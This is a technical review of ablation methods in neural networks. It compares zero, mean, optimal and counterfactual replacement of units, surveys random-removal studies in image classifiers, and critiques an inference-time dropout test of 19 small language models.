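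There is no general formula for a*, so it is estimated by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train networks. The mean is already optimal if the output depends linearly on the activation, with a slope that is independent of the activation, and the loss is the squared error. In that case, the gap is smallest when a has the smallest average squared distance from A(X), and the mean is the value that minimizes this distance. Most networks are far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

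An optimal constant also repairs the network slightly, because the experimenter fits it to the data after removing the unit. This makes it suitable for testing whether the network needs the information in the unit. It is less suitable for predicting what happens when a physical component breaks and outputs zero, because the harm from the misleading zero is then part of the real damage.

### How large the difference is in GPT-2 small

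Li and Janson measured these gaps in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. They removed each of the 156 components in turn and tested the model on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which it should complete with "John". For counterfactual replacement, they swapped the names in the prompts for other names chosen at random.

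| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, a better constant would have avoided almost nine tenths of the gap from zeroing it and two thirds of the gap from replacing it with its mean.

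A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the components in the same order of importance, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Zeroing agreed least with counterfactual replacement, and optimal constants agreed most. Li and Janson compare the other methods with counterfactual replacement because they regard it as probably the best earlier measure of deletion, but it can also spoof. Its average gap is more than eight times the average for optimal constants, although the two methods' gaps are close for the median component, so a few components must have very large counterfactual gaps.

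The choice of replacement also matters when most of the network is removed. In a second experiment, Li and Janson searched for the best set of connections between components to keep, and replaced the values passing along all the others. When they kept about 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, using optimal constants for the rest gave a gap 32% smaller than using counterfactual values, 62% smaller than using means and 88% smaller than using resampled values.

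If zeroing a unit barely changes the loss, the optimal gap is at least as small, so the network does not need that unit's information on the tested data (though another unit may hold a copy). If zeroing causes a large loss, the network may depend on the information, or the zero may have disrupted the later layers. The proof also applies to a whole mask, because the removed units count as one large component. A removal curve drawn with zeros can therefore overstate how much a network relies on its units. It can also favour one network over another merely because its units' averages are closer to zero.

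### Rescaling the remaining units

Standard dropout code zeroes activations at a rate of p and multiplies the surviving activations by 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a neuron receives 100 inputs, each with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.1, so their sum is 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, 80 inputs remain on average and the average sum falls to 8. Multiplying the remaining inputs by 1/0.8 = 1.25 brings the average back to 10. If the neuron's output is max(0, sum − 9), it is 1 without dropout. Removing a fifth of the inputs without rescaling typically reduces it to 0.

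Rescaling restores only the average of the summed input, which still varies from mask to mask. With 100 inputs and a dropout rate of 0.2, the number of surviving inputs has a standard deviation of 4. Each survivor now contributes 0.125, so the rescaled sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. This rises to 1 at a dropout rate of 0.5 and to 3 at a rate of 0.9. Rescaling also cannot recover lost information. If a mask removes the one input that carried the evidence, rescaling only amplifies the inputs that remain.

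Mean replacement also keeps the sum at 10, because the 20 removed inputs still contribute 0.1 each. But the remaining inputs keep their normal size instead of being scaled up, so the part of the sum that varies with the network's input shrinks by a fifth on average, which rescaling would have prevented.

Dropout at a rate of 0.2 also rescales the remaining units, so it is a different test from the procedure Morcos and colleagues describe, which sets 20% of the units to zero and leaves the rest alone. Strictly speaking, rescaling goes beyond removal.

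Normalisation layers can cancel the rescaling or add their own. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by its typical size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give the formula as

γᵢxᵢ / √(ε + mean of x²)

where γᵢ is a learned multiplier and ε is a small constant. With γᵢ = 1 and a negligible ε, the list (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13). If the experimenter sets the second number to zero, (3, 0) becomes (1.41, 0), so the surviving number is two thirds larger than before. Doubling it first, as dropout would at a rate of 0.5, makes no difference, because (6, 0) also becomes (1.41, 0).

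Removing an attention head has a more complicated effect. In a transformer, each position's list of numbers is a running sum of the token's initial values and the outputs of all earlier heads and feed-forward blocks. Later components normalise this sum before using it. Removing a head with a large output can shrink the sum, and normalisation then amplifies all the other contributions. Inserting an oversized value has the opposite effect. Rescaling does matter here, because it enlarges one part of the sum and leaves the others unchanged.

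Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, normally uses averages stored during training, so it does not adjust to missing units at test time. It subtracts a stored mean, so a zero inserted before this step usually becomes a nonzero number. To describe a removal test clearly, experimenters should therefore state whether they inserted the value before or after normalisation.

### When the choice changes the conclusion

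The evidence on zero and mean replacement conflicts. In GPT-2 small, zeroing did more damage on average than substituting the mean. Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, where setting feature maps to zero was significantly less damaging than setting them to their means. They computed a separate mean for each cell of a map, and because of this result used zero in all their other experiments.

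One possible explanation is how the activations are distributed. The units in those networks cannot go below zero, and many are at exactly zero whenever their pattern is absent. If a unit is at 0 for nine images in ten and at 10 for the tenth, its mean is 1, a value it never takes, while zero is its most common value. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably cause a drastic loss of performance, which fits this explanation, but they did not test the explanation.

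*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that, in language models, the choice between zeros and means matters when average activations are far from zero. It removed the 1% of units most responsive to grammar in seven models, once with zeros and once with means. In five of the models, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The average activations in these models were within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two methods inserted almost the same numbers. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero. Li and Janson's comparison also used a GPT-2 model, so the large disadvantage of zeroing relative to the mean may not carry over to newer models. When the means are near zero, agreement between the two methods is also weak evidence that a result would hold with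 other replacements.

Several studies from 2026 tried more than one replacement and reached the same main conclusion with each. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removed five attention heads they had identified as important for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 percentage points when they replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and by 36.3 points when they used means, a difference smaller than the variation between repeats. Li and Subramani compared zeros and means in five models on six tasks. The accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 when they removed heads and feed-forward blocks, and 0.80 or 0.86 when they removed neurons, depending on how they had selected them.

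Sometimes the pattern holds while the size of the drop changes greatly. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, removed small groups of neurons from Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on tasks of the same kind as those used to select the neurons:

| Type of task | Drop with counterfactual values | Drop with means | Drop with zeros |
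|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

With every replacement, the neurons mattered more for their own type of task than for the others. But counterfactual values caused drops two to eight times as large as the other methods. Han and colleagues explain that these values actively push the model towards the wrong answer. The selection procedure probably contributed too, because it chose neurons by their estimated effect under counterfactual replacement. Neither zeros nor means consistently caused smaller drops than the other.

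The top of a ranking changes least when the replacement value changes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested the model's recall of facts. The first feed-forward block ranked highest whether the replacements were zeros, means or swapped values, although the measured effects differed in size. A dominant component can keep its rank even if the many weaker ones change order, and the correlation of 0.590 in Li and Janson's comparison suggests that they do.

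The choice of replacement can also determine whether a test distinguishes two groups of units. *Thinking Sparks!* found that, with mean replacement, removing either a set of heads linked to reasoning or a set from the base model reduced performance from about 60 to about 50. The study relies mainly on zeroing, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under complete removal. The choice of replacement can also change how methods for finding important components rank. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that some gradient-based methods, which estimate importance without removing anything, did well when the final test used swapped values but much worse when it used zeros.

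Optimal constants would avoid much of this ambiguity, but they are hard to use in a random removal test because the best value for one unit depends on which others are missing. Li and Janson consider it intractable to fit new constants for every candidate set of connections, so in their search they fitted one constant per component while randomly varying which connections were active. Someone running hundreds of random masks could do the same, or could repeat a few of the masks with mean values and check whether the networks being compared still rank in the same order.

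## What random removal showed in image classifiers

The best-known random removal tests, from 2017 and 2018, used image classifiers. The experimenters removed parts by setting them to zero, so their results may overstate how much the networks depended on those parts.

### AlexNet, one layer at a time

Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, damaged AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers followed by three dense layers that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They measured top-5 accuracy, the fraction of photographs for which the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The intact network scored 0.791, while random guessing would score 0.005.

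In each test, the experimenters damaged one layer by setting some of the connections into it (its weights) to zero. They zeroed either a random share of the weights or every weight into a random share of the layer's nodes. A node is a neuron in a dense layer and a whole feature map in a convolutional layer, so only the second method removes units. They averaged three to five runs per setting, each with a new random choice.

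Removing half the connections into any one of AlexNet's top three convolutional layers left accuracy at 0.708 or higher. Removing half the connections into the second layer reduced accuracy to 0.607, and doing so in the first layer reduced it to 0.269. For the first two dense layers, removing even 80% of the connections reduced the network's performance by less than 5%. Cheney and colleagues did not find this surprising, because AlexNet had been trained with dropout in those layers.

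The first layer may be fragile partly because its errors pass through every later layer. Cheney and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the damage was about the same in the third, fourth and fifth layers, even though each has a different number of layers after it. They suggest that later layers can use several overlapping features, whereas the first has only pixels. The layers also differ in size, so half of the first layer is 48 feature maps and half of the third is 192.

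They report that the differences between the first two layers and the top three are significant at p < 0.05. But with three runs per setting, an exact two-sided version of their test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even if every run in one group beats every run in the other. The size of the gap is better evidence of a difference than the p-values.

Removing whole nodes reduced accuracy more than removing the same share of connections in nearly every comparison. In the first layer, removing half the nodes reduced the network's performance by over 95%, to an accuracy below 0.04, compared with 0.269 after removing half the connections. In the second to fifth layers, accuracy fell almost in a straight line as more nodes were removed, like the curve of Network B in the ten-unit example, which keeps its answer in a single unit. As more connections were removed, accuracy in these layers changed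 little at first and then dropped steeply, more like the curve of Network A.

Cheney and colleagues' explanation is that removing a feature map loses its feature completely if no other map detects it, whereas a map that has lost half its inputs can often still detect its feature because the remaining inputs carry overlapping evidence. Their main result, that AlexNet loses less than 30% of its performance when over 70% of the connections into an upper layer are removed, does not carry over to removing units.

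### Networks that memorised random labels

Morcos and colleagues asked whether removing units harms a network that has memorised its training data more than one that has learned a general pattern. To produce memorising networks, they shuffled a fraction of the training labels among the images, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Because no pattern connects such an image to its label, a network can only get it right by memorising it. They scored the networks with units removed on the training images, shuffled labels included, because a network trained on random labels has no general pattern to apply to new images.

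On all three datasets (handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy significantly faster as units were removed. In some cases, though, a network trained with more shuffled labels kept more of its accuracy than one trained with fewer.

Removing units one by one could miss some kinds of fragility, because a network may rely on a combination of units, such as the sum of two activations. Morcos and colleagues use the term "direction" for both single units and weighted combinations. To test combinations, they added random noise to all the units at once, scaled to each unit's normal variation, and gradually increased it. The digit and CIFAR-10 networks trained on shuffled labels were again clearly more sensitive.

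The proposed explanation is that memorising takes more capacity than learning a rule. A memorising network should therefore use more directions, so removing one at random is more likely to remove one that the network needs. Suppose a network has 100 units and makes errors whenever it loses one that it needs. If it needs 10 of them, removing five at random has a 42% chance of removing at least one needed unit. If it needs 40, the chance is 93%.

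The weak point in this argument is its assumption that a network needs the units it uses. Network A uses more units than Network B but is less fragile. Memorising makes a network more fragile only if the extra units it uses are not backups for one another.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training images, they searched for the most important units and removed them one at a time until the network's prediction changed. This took 5.1 removals on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The removals for a mislabelled image also did less harm to the network's performance on the rest of the training set.

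These removals were targeted, so the results do not directly predict a random removal curve. But they suggest another reason for the fragility, which is that each memorised answer depends on only a few units and fails when a few are removed, whether or not the network as a whole uses more directions. Both explanations predict a steeper curve, so the experiments with shuffled labels cannot be used to distinguish between them.

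### Predicting test accuracy from the removal curve

Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the same relationship holds for ordinary training. They trained 200 networks of identical design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed in their starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction at each training step. The five networks that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

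Across all 200 networks, those with a larger area under the removal curve tended to have a smaller generalisation error. The networks fell into separate clusters, and differences between clusters alone can produce a strong overall correlation, but Morcos and colleagues note that the relationship also appeared within clusters.

They then tried using the area to choose training settings. They trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of settings, varying the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples behind each correction). The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. In repeated trials, they drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one with the largest area:

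| The setting picked was | Picking by area | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| the best | 13% of trials | 2% |
| among the best five | 83% | 10% |
| among the best ten | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was 1 percentage point below that of the best available network. The area also worked as a warning during training. In a digit classifier, it began to fall when the loss on test images began to diverge from the loss on training images. Computing the area requires only training images, so the method could be useful when there is too little labelled data to set some aside.

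The learning rate varied in both experiments, which weakens them as evidence about removal. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), a large comparison of ways to predict test performance, lists some patterns that researchers have commonly observed.

 

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* notes that higher learning rates (up to a limit) and smaller batches go with a smaller gap between training and test performance. Learning rate and batch size are the two settings that Morcos and colleagues varied in their sweep.

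Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that large learning rates produced networks that were both easier to compress and less reliant on misleading cues in the training data. A high learning rate could therefore raise test accuracy and flatten the removal curve without either effect causing the other.

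The area identifies good learning rates whatever the reason, but the reason matters a great deal when comparing two networks trained with the same settings, or two different designs, because the figure of 0.914 may not apply there. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), on a contest to predict how well networks generalise, warns that many such measures work on only one dataset or track only one kind of change in settings. A related measure has some broader support. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that the sensitivity of a network's training loss to pruning predicts generalisation across models trained with different settings.

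All the test images in these experiments came from the same distribution as the training images. A high area went with good performance on more photographs of the same kind, but the experiments did not test whether this holds under blur, new cameras or any other distribution shift. Morcos and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### Networks trained with dropout

Dropout removes random units during training, but Morcos and colleagues suspected that it protects a network against later removal only up to the rate used in training. A memorising network with enough capacity could copy each piece of information into several units, and training would favour just enough copies to withstand that rate.

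Suppose a network stores copies of each fact in three units and needs ten facts to classify an image. It loses a fact only if all three units are removed. If each unit is removed independently with probability p, the chance of losing a given fact is p³, and the chance that all ten survive is (1 − p³)¹⁰.

| Share of units removed | Chance of losing a given fact | Chance that all ten survive |
|---|---|---|
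| 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 76% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 26% |

A test at 10% would make this network look almost immune to damage.

To check the prediction, Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on either correct or fully random labels. Both kinds of network lost very little training accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate used in training. Soon after that point, the networks trained on random labels began to fail, and they degraded much faster than those trained on correct labels. The dropout rate made little difference to the robustness of the networks trained on correct labels. These results fit the copying explanation, although the experiment did not look for the copies themselves.

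Passing a removal test at the rate used in training is weak evidence of anything beyond successful training, because a network that had learned only random labels also passed. A more informative test continues well past that rate and compares the shapes of the curves.

Dropout does not reliably prevent memorising either. The random-label networks in the digit experiment took longer to train and reached worse solutions at higher dropout rates, but a CIFAR-10 network that Maini and colleagues trained with standard dropout still fitted 99.5% of its wrong labels. They then designed a version of dropout that keeps some units always on and reserves a few others for each training example. After training, they removed all the reserved units. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 3.1% on the mislabelled training images and from 99.9% to 90.8% on the correctly labelled ones, but rose from 79.3% to 82.7% on new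 images. Because removing units can lower training accuracy while raising test accuracy, removal curves should be labelled with the set of images used.

Dropout in one layer can also make another layer more fragile. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, applied 50% dropout of whole feature maps to the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet. Single units in that layer then mattered much less to any one class, but those in the fourth layer mattered more. Testing only the fifth layer would have missed the change in the fourth.

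Batch normalisation seems to make networks rely less on single units, even when no units are randomly removed during training. Morcos and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to unit removal than networks trained without it.

### Class selectivity

Some units respond mainly to one class, such as dogs, and it is natural to assume that these are the important ones. Morcos and colleagues measured this property with a selectivity index:

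selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

Researchers removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with how much its removal raised test loss. In the digit classifier, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect.

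A unit's depth complicates such comparisons. In the networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, selectivity increased with depth, but removing units did more harm in early layers. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) had the same problem when it removed neurons starting with those that carried the least information about the class. Most of these were in the first hidden layer, where they detect general features that the second layer combines. Removing them did serious damage, but this is better evidence that the first layer is important than that selective neurons are unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the 2018 study as confirming the result for single units but suggesting, from tests on groups of units, that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

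*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing units from a trained network can show whether selectivity matters to the finished network, but not whether the network needed to develop it during training. If two selective units can substitute for each other, removing only one at a time also makes both look unimportant.

### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much its removal changes overall accuracy, but argued that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They trained AlexNet and the newer ResNet18 on ImageNet and on Places, which contains photographs of 365 types of scene. They removed one unit at a time and recorded the change in accuracy for each class.

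One unit in the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the three convolutional layers plotted, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. But for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

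Removing units can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy, because each class makes up a small share of the images. With 365 equally common classes, a removal that reduced accuracy on one class from 100% to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the drop would be 0.1 points.

The largest drop among hundreds of classes will be well above zero by chance alone, so it should be compared with the largest drop expected by chance. Suppose a removal changes 5% of answers at random, making as many correct answers wrong as wrong answers correct. Places has 200 test images per class, so the change in a class's accuracy would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the largest drop among its 365 classes would typically be about 5 points. ImageNet has 50 images per class, so the largest drop among its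 1,000 classes would typically be about 10 points. Drops of 23 or 50 points are far larger than expected by chance, but a drop of 10 points on ImageNet might not be.

As a control, Zhou and colleagues also removed a random direction, a mixture of all the units in the layer, instead of a single unit. The largest drops in accuracy on individual classes were smaller than when they removed single units, so the damage to particular classes is not simply what any removal of that size would cause. The damaged classes also made sense, since removing the bed unit lowered accuracy on rooms with beds.

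Selectivity was more informative about the effects on individual classes. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class. Given only a unit's selectivity for each class, a simple model was right 38% of the time about which class the unit's removal would hurt most, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) repeated the class-by-class measurement on Morcos and colleagues' networks and found a real but weak relationship, with a correlation of about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical to one class, but many were unimportant.

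Removing several units at random can fail to show how much a class depends on particular units. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the five units most important to a class lowered that class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number at random made a negligible difference.

Recent studies have found similar patterns outside image classifiers. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removed 22 neurons that an audio model used for both angry and happy speech. Accuracy on those two emotions fell, whereas removing random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. In a music test, removing 26 neurons shared by classical and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop, while removing random neurons changed nothing.

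Average accuracy for a class can hide damage to a small group within it. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of birds in which most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. They removed up to three feature maps from a classifier, chosen by how strongly the loss depended on them. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the unusual combinations, such as a landbird on water, but by at most 2.2 on the usual ones. Since the usual combinations make up most of each class, accuracy by class would largely hide this difference. Accuracy on new images stayed relatively stable, which suggests that these maps helped the network memorise the unusual training images.

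### Harder tasks and sparser networks

A steep removal curve can also mean that the task is hard. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons to tell two digits apart. Some learned an easy pair, 0 and 7, and others a hard pair, 7 and 9. Both groups were highly accurate when intact. As the researchers removed connections, starting with the smallest weights, the networks trained on the hard pair lost accuracy much faster. Adding random noise to the weights had the same effect.

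Fitting shuffled labels requires memorising, but it is also an extremely hard task. The networks for 7 and 9 were fragile even though they generalised well, so a steep curve does not by itself show that a network has memorised its training data, and comparing the curves of networks trained on different tasks can be misleading.

Jankowski and colleagues also damaged single layers of DistilBERT, a small language model, and tested it on finding names in text. The early layers were more fragile than the late ones, as in AlexNet.

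Spare connections are another likely source of robustness. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers that had only 1% of the possible connections in their main layers throughout training. When they removed connections at random, accuracy declined steadily from the start, without the early plateau seen in AlexNet's upper convolutional layers, and reached its minimum at around 80% removed. This would be expected if AlexNet's plateau comes from spare connections, but the comparison is loose because the networks and tasks differed, Sulyok and colleagues damaged several layers instead of one, and they did not test a dense network on the same data.

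In these sparse networks, the effect of removing weights depended heavily on the order. Removing the smallest weights first did little harm even when 80% of them were gone, while removing the largest first brought accuracy to its minimum after only a few percent had been removed. The steady decline under random removal averages the effects of removing connections that hardly matter and a few that matter a lot.

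The size of a weight is still only a rough guide to its importance. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked individual weights by size and by the accuracy lost when each was set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only about 25% of their weights, compared with 10% for unrelated rankings. Part of the mismatch may be measurement error, because removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy by hardly more than noise. The large weights clearly mattered as a group. Adding the same small constant to the largest tenth of the weights in a CIFAR-10 classifier lowered accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth.

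## Dropout switched on at inference in language models

Removing units from an image classifier usually takes special code, but software for language models often has dropout layers built in. The easiest damage test for a language model is therefore to leave these layers on after training and run the same items many times. The results are easy to misread, partly because dropout layers do not remove whole neurons or attention heads.

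### Where dropout acts in a transformer

Attention dropout randomly zeroes some of the weights a head gives to other positions, and rescales the rest, before the head uses them to sum the values. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the token "keys" and weights of 0.2 and 0.1 to two other tokens. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the weight on "keys" has a one in ten chance of becoming zero. If the other two weights survive, rescaling raises them to about 0.22 and 0.11, so the head's output contains nothing from "keys" and the weights sum to only a third of their usual total. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a hundred tokens loses about ten of them, which usually changes its output much less. Attention dropout therefore does the most harm to heads that fetch information from one position.

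Output dropout acts on the numbers that an attention or feed-forward block adds to the running sum at each position. With 512 numbers per position and a rate of 0.1, it sets about 51 of them to zero, with a different set at each position. Every neuron in a feed-forward block contributes to all 512 numbers, so dropout removes a little of each neuron's contribution rather than removing any neuron entirely. It doesn't change the sum built up by earlier layers.

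Tolerating dropout at a rate of 0.1 is therefore not the same as tolerating the loss of a tenth of the heads or neurons. It can also be unclear which parts a dropout setting affects. BERT's standard software has one setting for the attention weights and another for the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks and the initial values of the tokens. An experimenter who raises the second setting to study feed-forward blocks also disturbs the attention blocks' outputs and the tokens' initial values.

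In the usual software for Llama and Qwen models, the only built-in dropout is on the attention weights, and its default rate is zero, so switching dropout on without changing the rate has no effect. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout to decide when a large model's output is too uncertain to train a smaller model on. It forces the dropout layers on because some models come with dropout disabled, and checks that the resulting uncertainty estimate is not degenerate.

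### A test of 19 small models

Caiado and Hahsler tested models of up to about 355 million parameters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. They built 1,000 true/false items from two datasets. Half came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each contained a question, a short piece of the passage, and either the right answer or the answer to a different question. The other half came from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Each contained a scene and either its real continuation or a wrong one.

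The paper calls the SQuAD items "memory" and the HellaSwag items "reasoning". The "memory" label is doubtful because each item supplies part of the passage, and an answer borrowed from another question often doesn't fit. If the question asks for a year and the proposed answer is a person's name, a model can reject the answer without remembering any facts.

Caiado and Hahsler fine-tuned each model on 800 items and tested it on the other 200, 100 of each type. The 1,000 test samples mentioned in the abstract are the whole dataset. They ran 100 passes at each of five dropout settings. The accuracies below are averages over the 19 models, and the last column shows how much of the original advantage over guessing remained on the memory items.

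| Attention rate | Feed-forward rate | Memory accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Memory advantage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.804 | 0.508 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.792 | 0.492 | 96% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.479 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.494 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.497 | 11% |

### Why reasoning accuracy did not fall

Caiado and Hahsler suggest that dropout destroys the precise activations needed to recall a fact, while reasoning uses redundant circuits, enough of which survive. But the models scored 50.8% on the reasoning items before any dropout, and guessing scores about 50%. The apparent robustness of reasoning is therefore a floor effect, because accuracy was already at chance and could not fall.

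One model, DeBERTa-v3-small, could have provided a real test because it scored 66.9% on reasoning at a rate of 0.1, more than three standard errors above chance. The other 18 models averaged 48.2%. If DeBERTa-v3-small had dropped to 50% at a higher rate, the average over all 19 models would have fallen by only 0.9 points, so one cannot tell from the table whether this happened. The paper lists individual models' accuracies only for the two mildest settings.

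The spread between runs is another reason to doubt that reasoning was stable. A model that flipped a coin for each of 100 items would have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the five most accurate models had standard deviations of 4.5 to 5.3 points on reasoning. This suggests that many of their answers changed almost at random between runs while the average stayed the same.

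However, the published standard deviations cannot all be right. A model's overall accuracy in a run is the average of its scores on the two halves of the test, so the standard deviation of its overall accuracy must be at least half the difference between the standard deviations of those two scores. For DeBERTa-v3-small, this minimum is 1.94 points, but the paper reports 1.61. Three of the other four most accurate models have the same problem.

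The chance level may also differ from 50%. Each set of 500 items contained equal numbers of true and false statements, but Caiado and Hahsler describe balancing the test split only by type of task. A random 100 of the 500 would contain 50 true statements on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a model that always answered "true" could easily score 46% or 54%. The memory accuracies of 53.8% and 53.3% may therefore be at chance level too. If so, the table cannot show whether adding heavy attention dropout to heavy feed-forward dropout lowers accuracy further.

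### Models with no spread between runs

The most stable models might also have scored at chance, if they gave the same answer to every item. Caiado and Hahsler report a standard deviation of 0.000 for the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo at a dropout rate of 0.1. They do not list its accuracy, but their averages give some indication of it.

The five GPT-type models averaged 82.2% on the memory items at this setting. One of them, tiny-gpt2, is a miniature model that programmers use to test software. It has only two numbers per position, so it was probably guessing, which would give a score of about 50%. GPT-Neo probably scored well above chance, because if it had also been at 50%, the other three models would have needed to average more than 100%.

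That makes GPT-Neo's zero spread harder to explain, because 100 sets of random masks should have changed at least a few answers. The simplest explanation is that dropout was never on. GPT-Neo's default dropout rates are zero, and its dropout settings have different names from those in BERT and GPT-2. Caiado and Hahsler wrote code to translate between the names, but if that code didn't cover GPT-Neo's, the rates would have stayed at zero and all 100 runs would have been identical.

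A similar oversight could explain why ALBERT's accuracy varied when the dropout rates were supposedly zero. ALBERT has a third dropout setting, for its final classification layer, with a default of 0.1. Changing only the attention and feed-forward rates would have left dropout on in that layer.

Two of the least stable models performed at chance. At a dropout rate of 0.1, a version of RoBERTa already trained on SQuAD scored 49.7% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and ALBERT scored 48.9% with a standard deviation of 3.4. Random guessing on 200 items would give a standard deviation of 3.5. Ranking models by standard deviation alone would therefore put a model with no working dropout at the top and models whose accuracy had fallen to chance at the bottom, without measuring how quickly their accuracy fell.

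### How many models lost accuracy

Ten of the 19 models were more accurate with dropout off than at a rate of 0.1. The abstract describes this as severe degradation in 53% of models, but six of the ten lost 4.4 points or less. The other four lost 6.2, 10.0, 15.1 and 24 points, with the largest loss in the SQuAD version of RoBERTa. If dropout only moved accuracy slightly up or down at random, about half of the models would still do better without it.

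The individual losses are also hard to reconcile with the averages. Overall accuracy fell from 65.6% to 64.2% on average, a net loss of about 27 points across 19 models, but the five largest losses alone add up to 59.5 points. The nine models that did not lose accuracy must therefore have gained more than 3 points each on average, which is a surprising effect for random damage.

One possible explanation is that each dropout setting had its own fine-tuned weights. Caiado and Hahsler write that they tested each model at five settings after training, which implies a single set of weights. But they also write that they changed the dropout rates before loading the checkpoints. If they fine-tuned the models again for each setting, some of the differences would come from training. Fine-tuning on only 800 examples sometimes fails completely, and a failed run would look like a collapse to chance.

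The paper's conclusion gives a third set of numbers, reporting that high dropout lowered memory accuracy by 8.7 points and reasoning accuracy by 2.3. The table shows falls of 27.1 and 1.1 points between no dropout and the highest setting, and the abstract agrees with the table.

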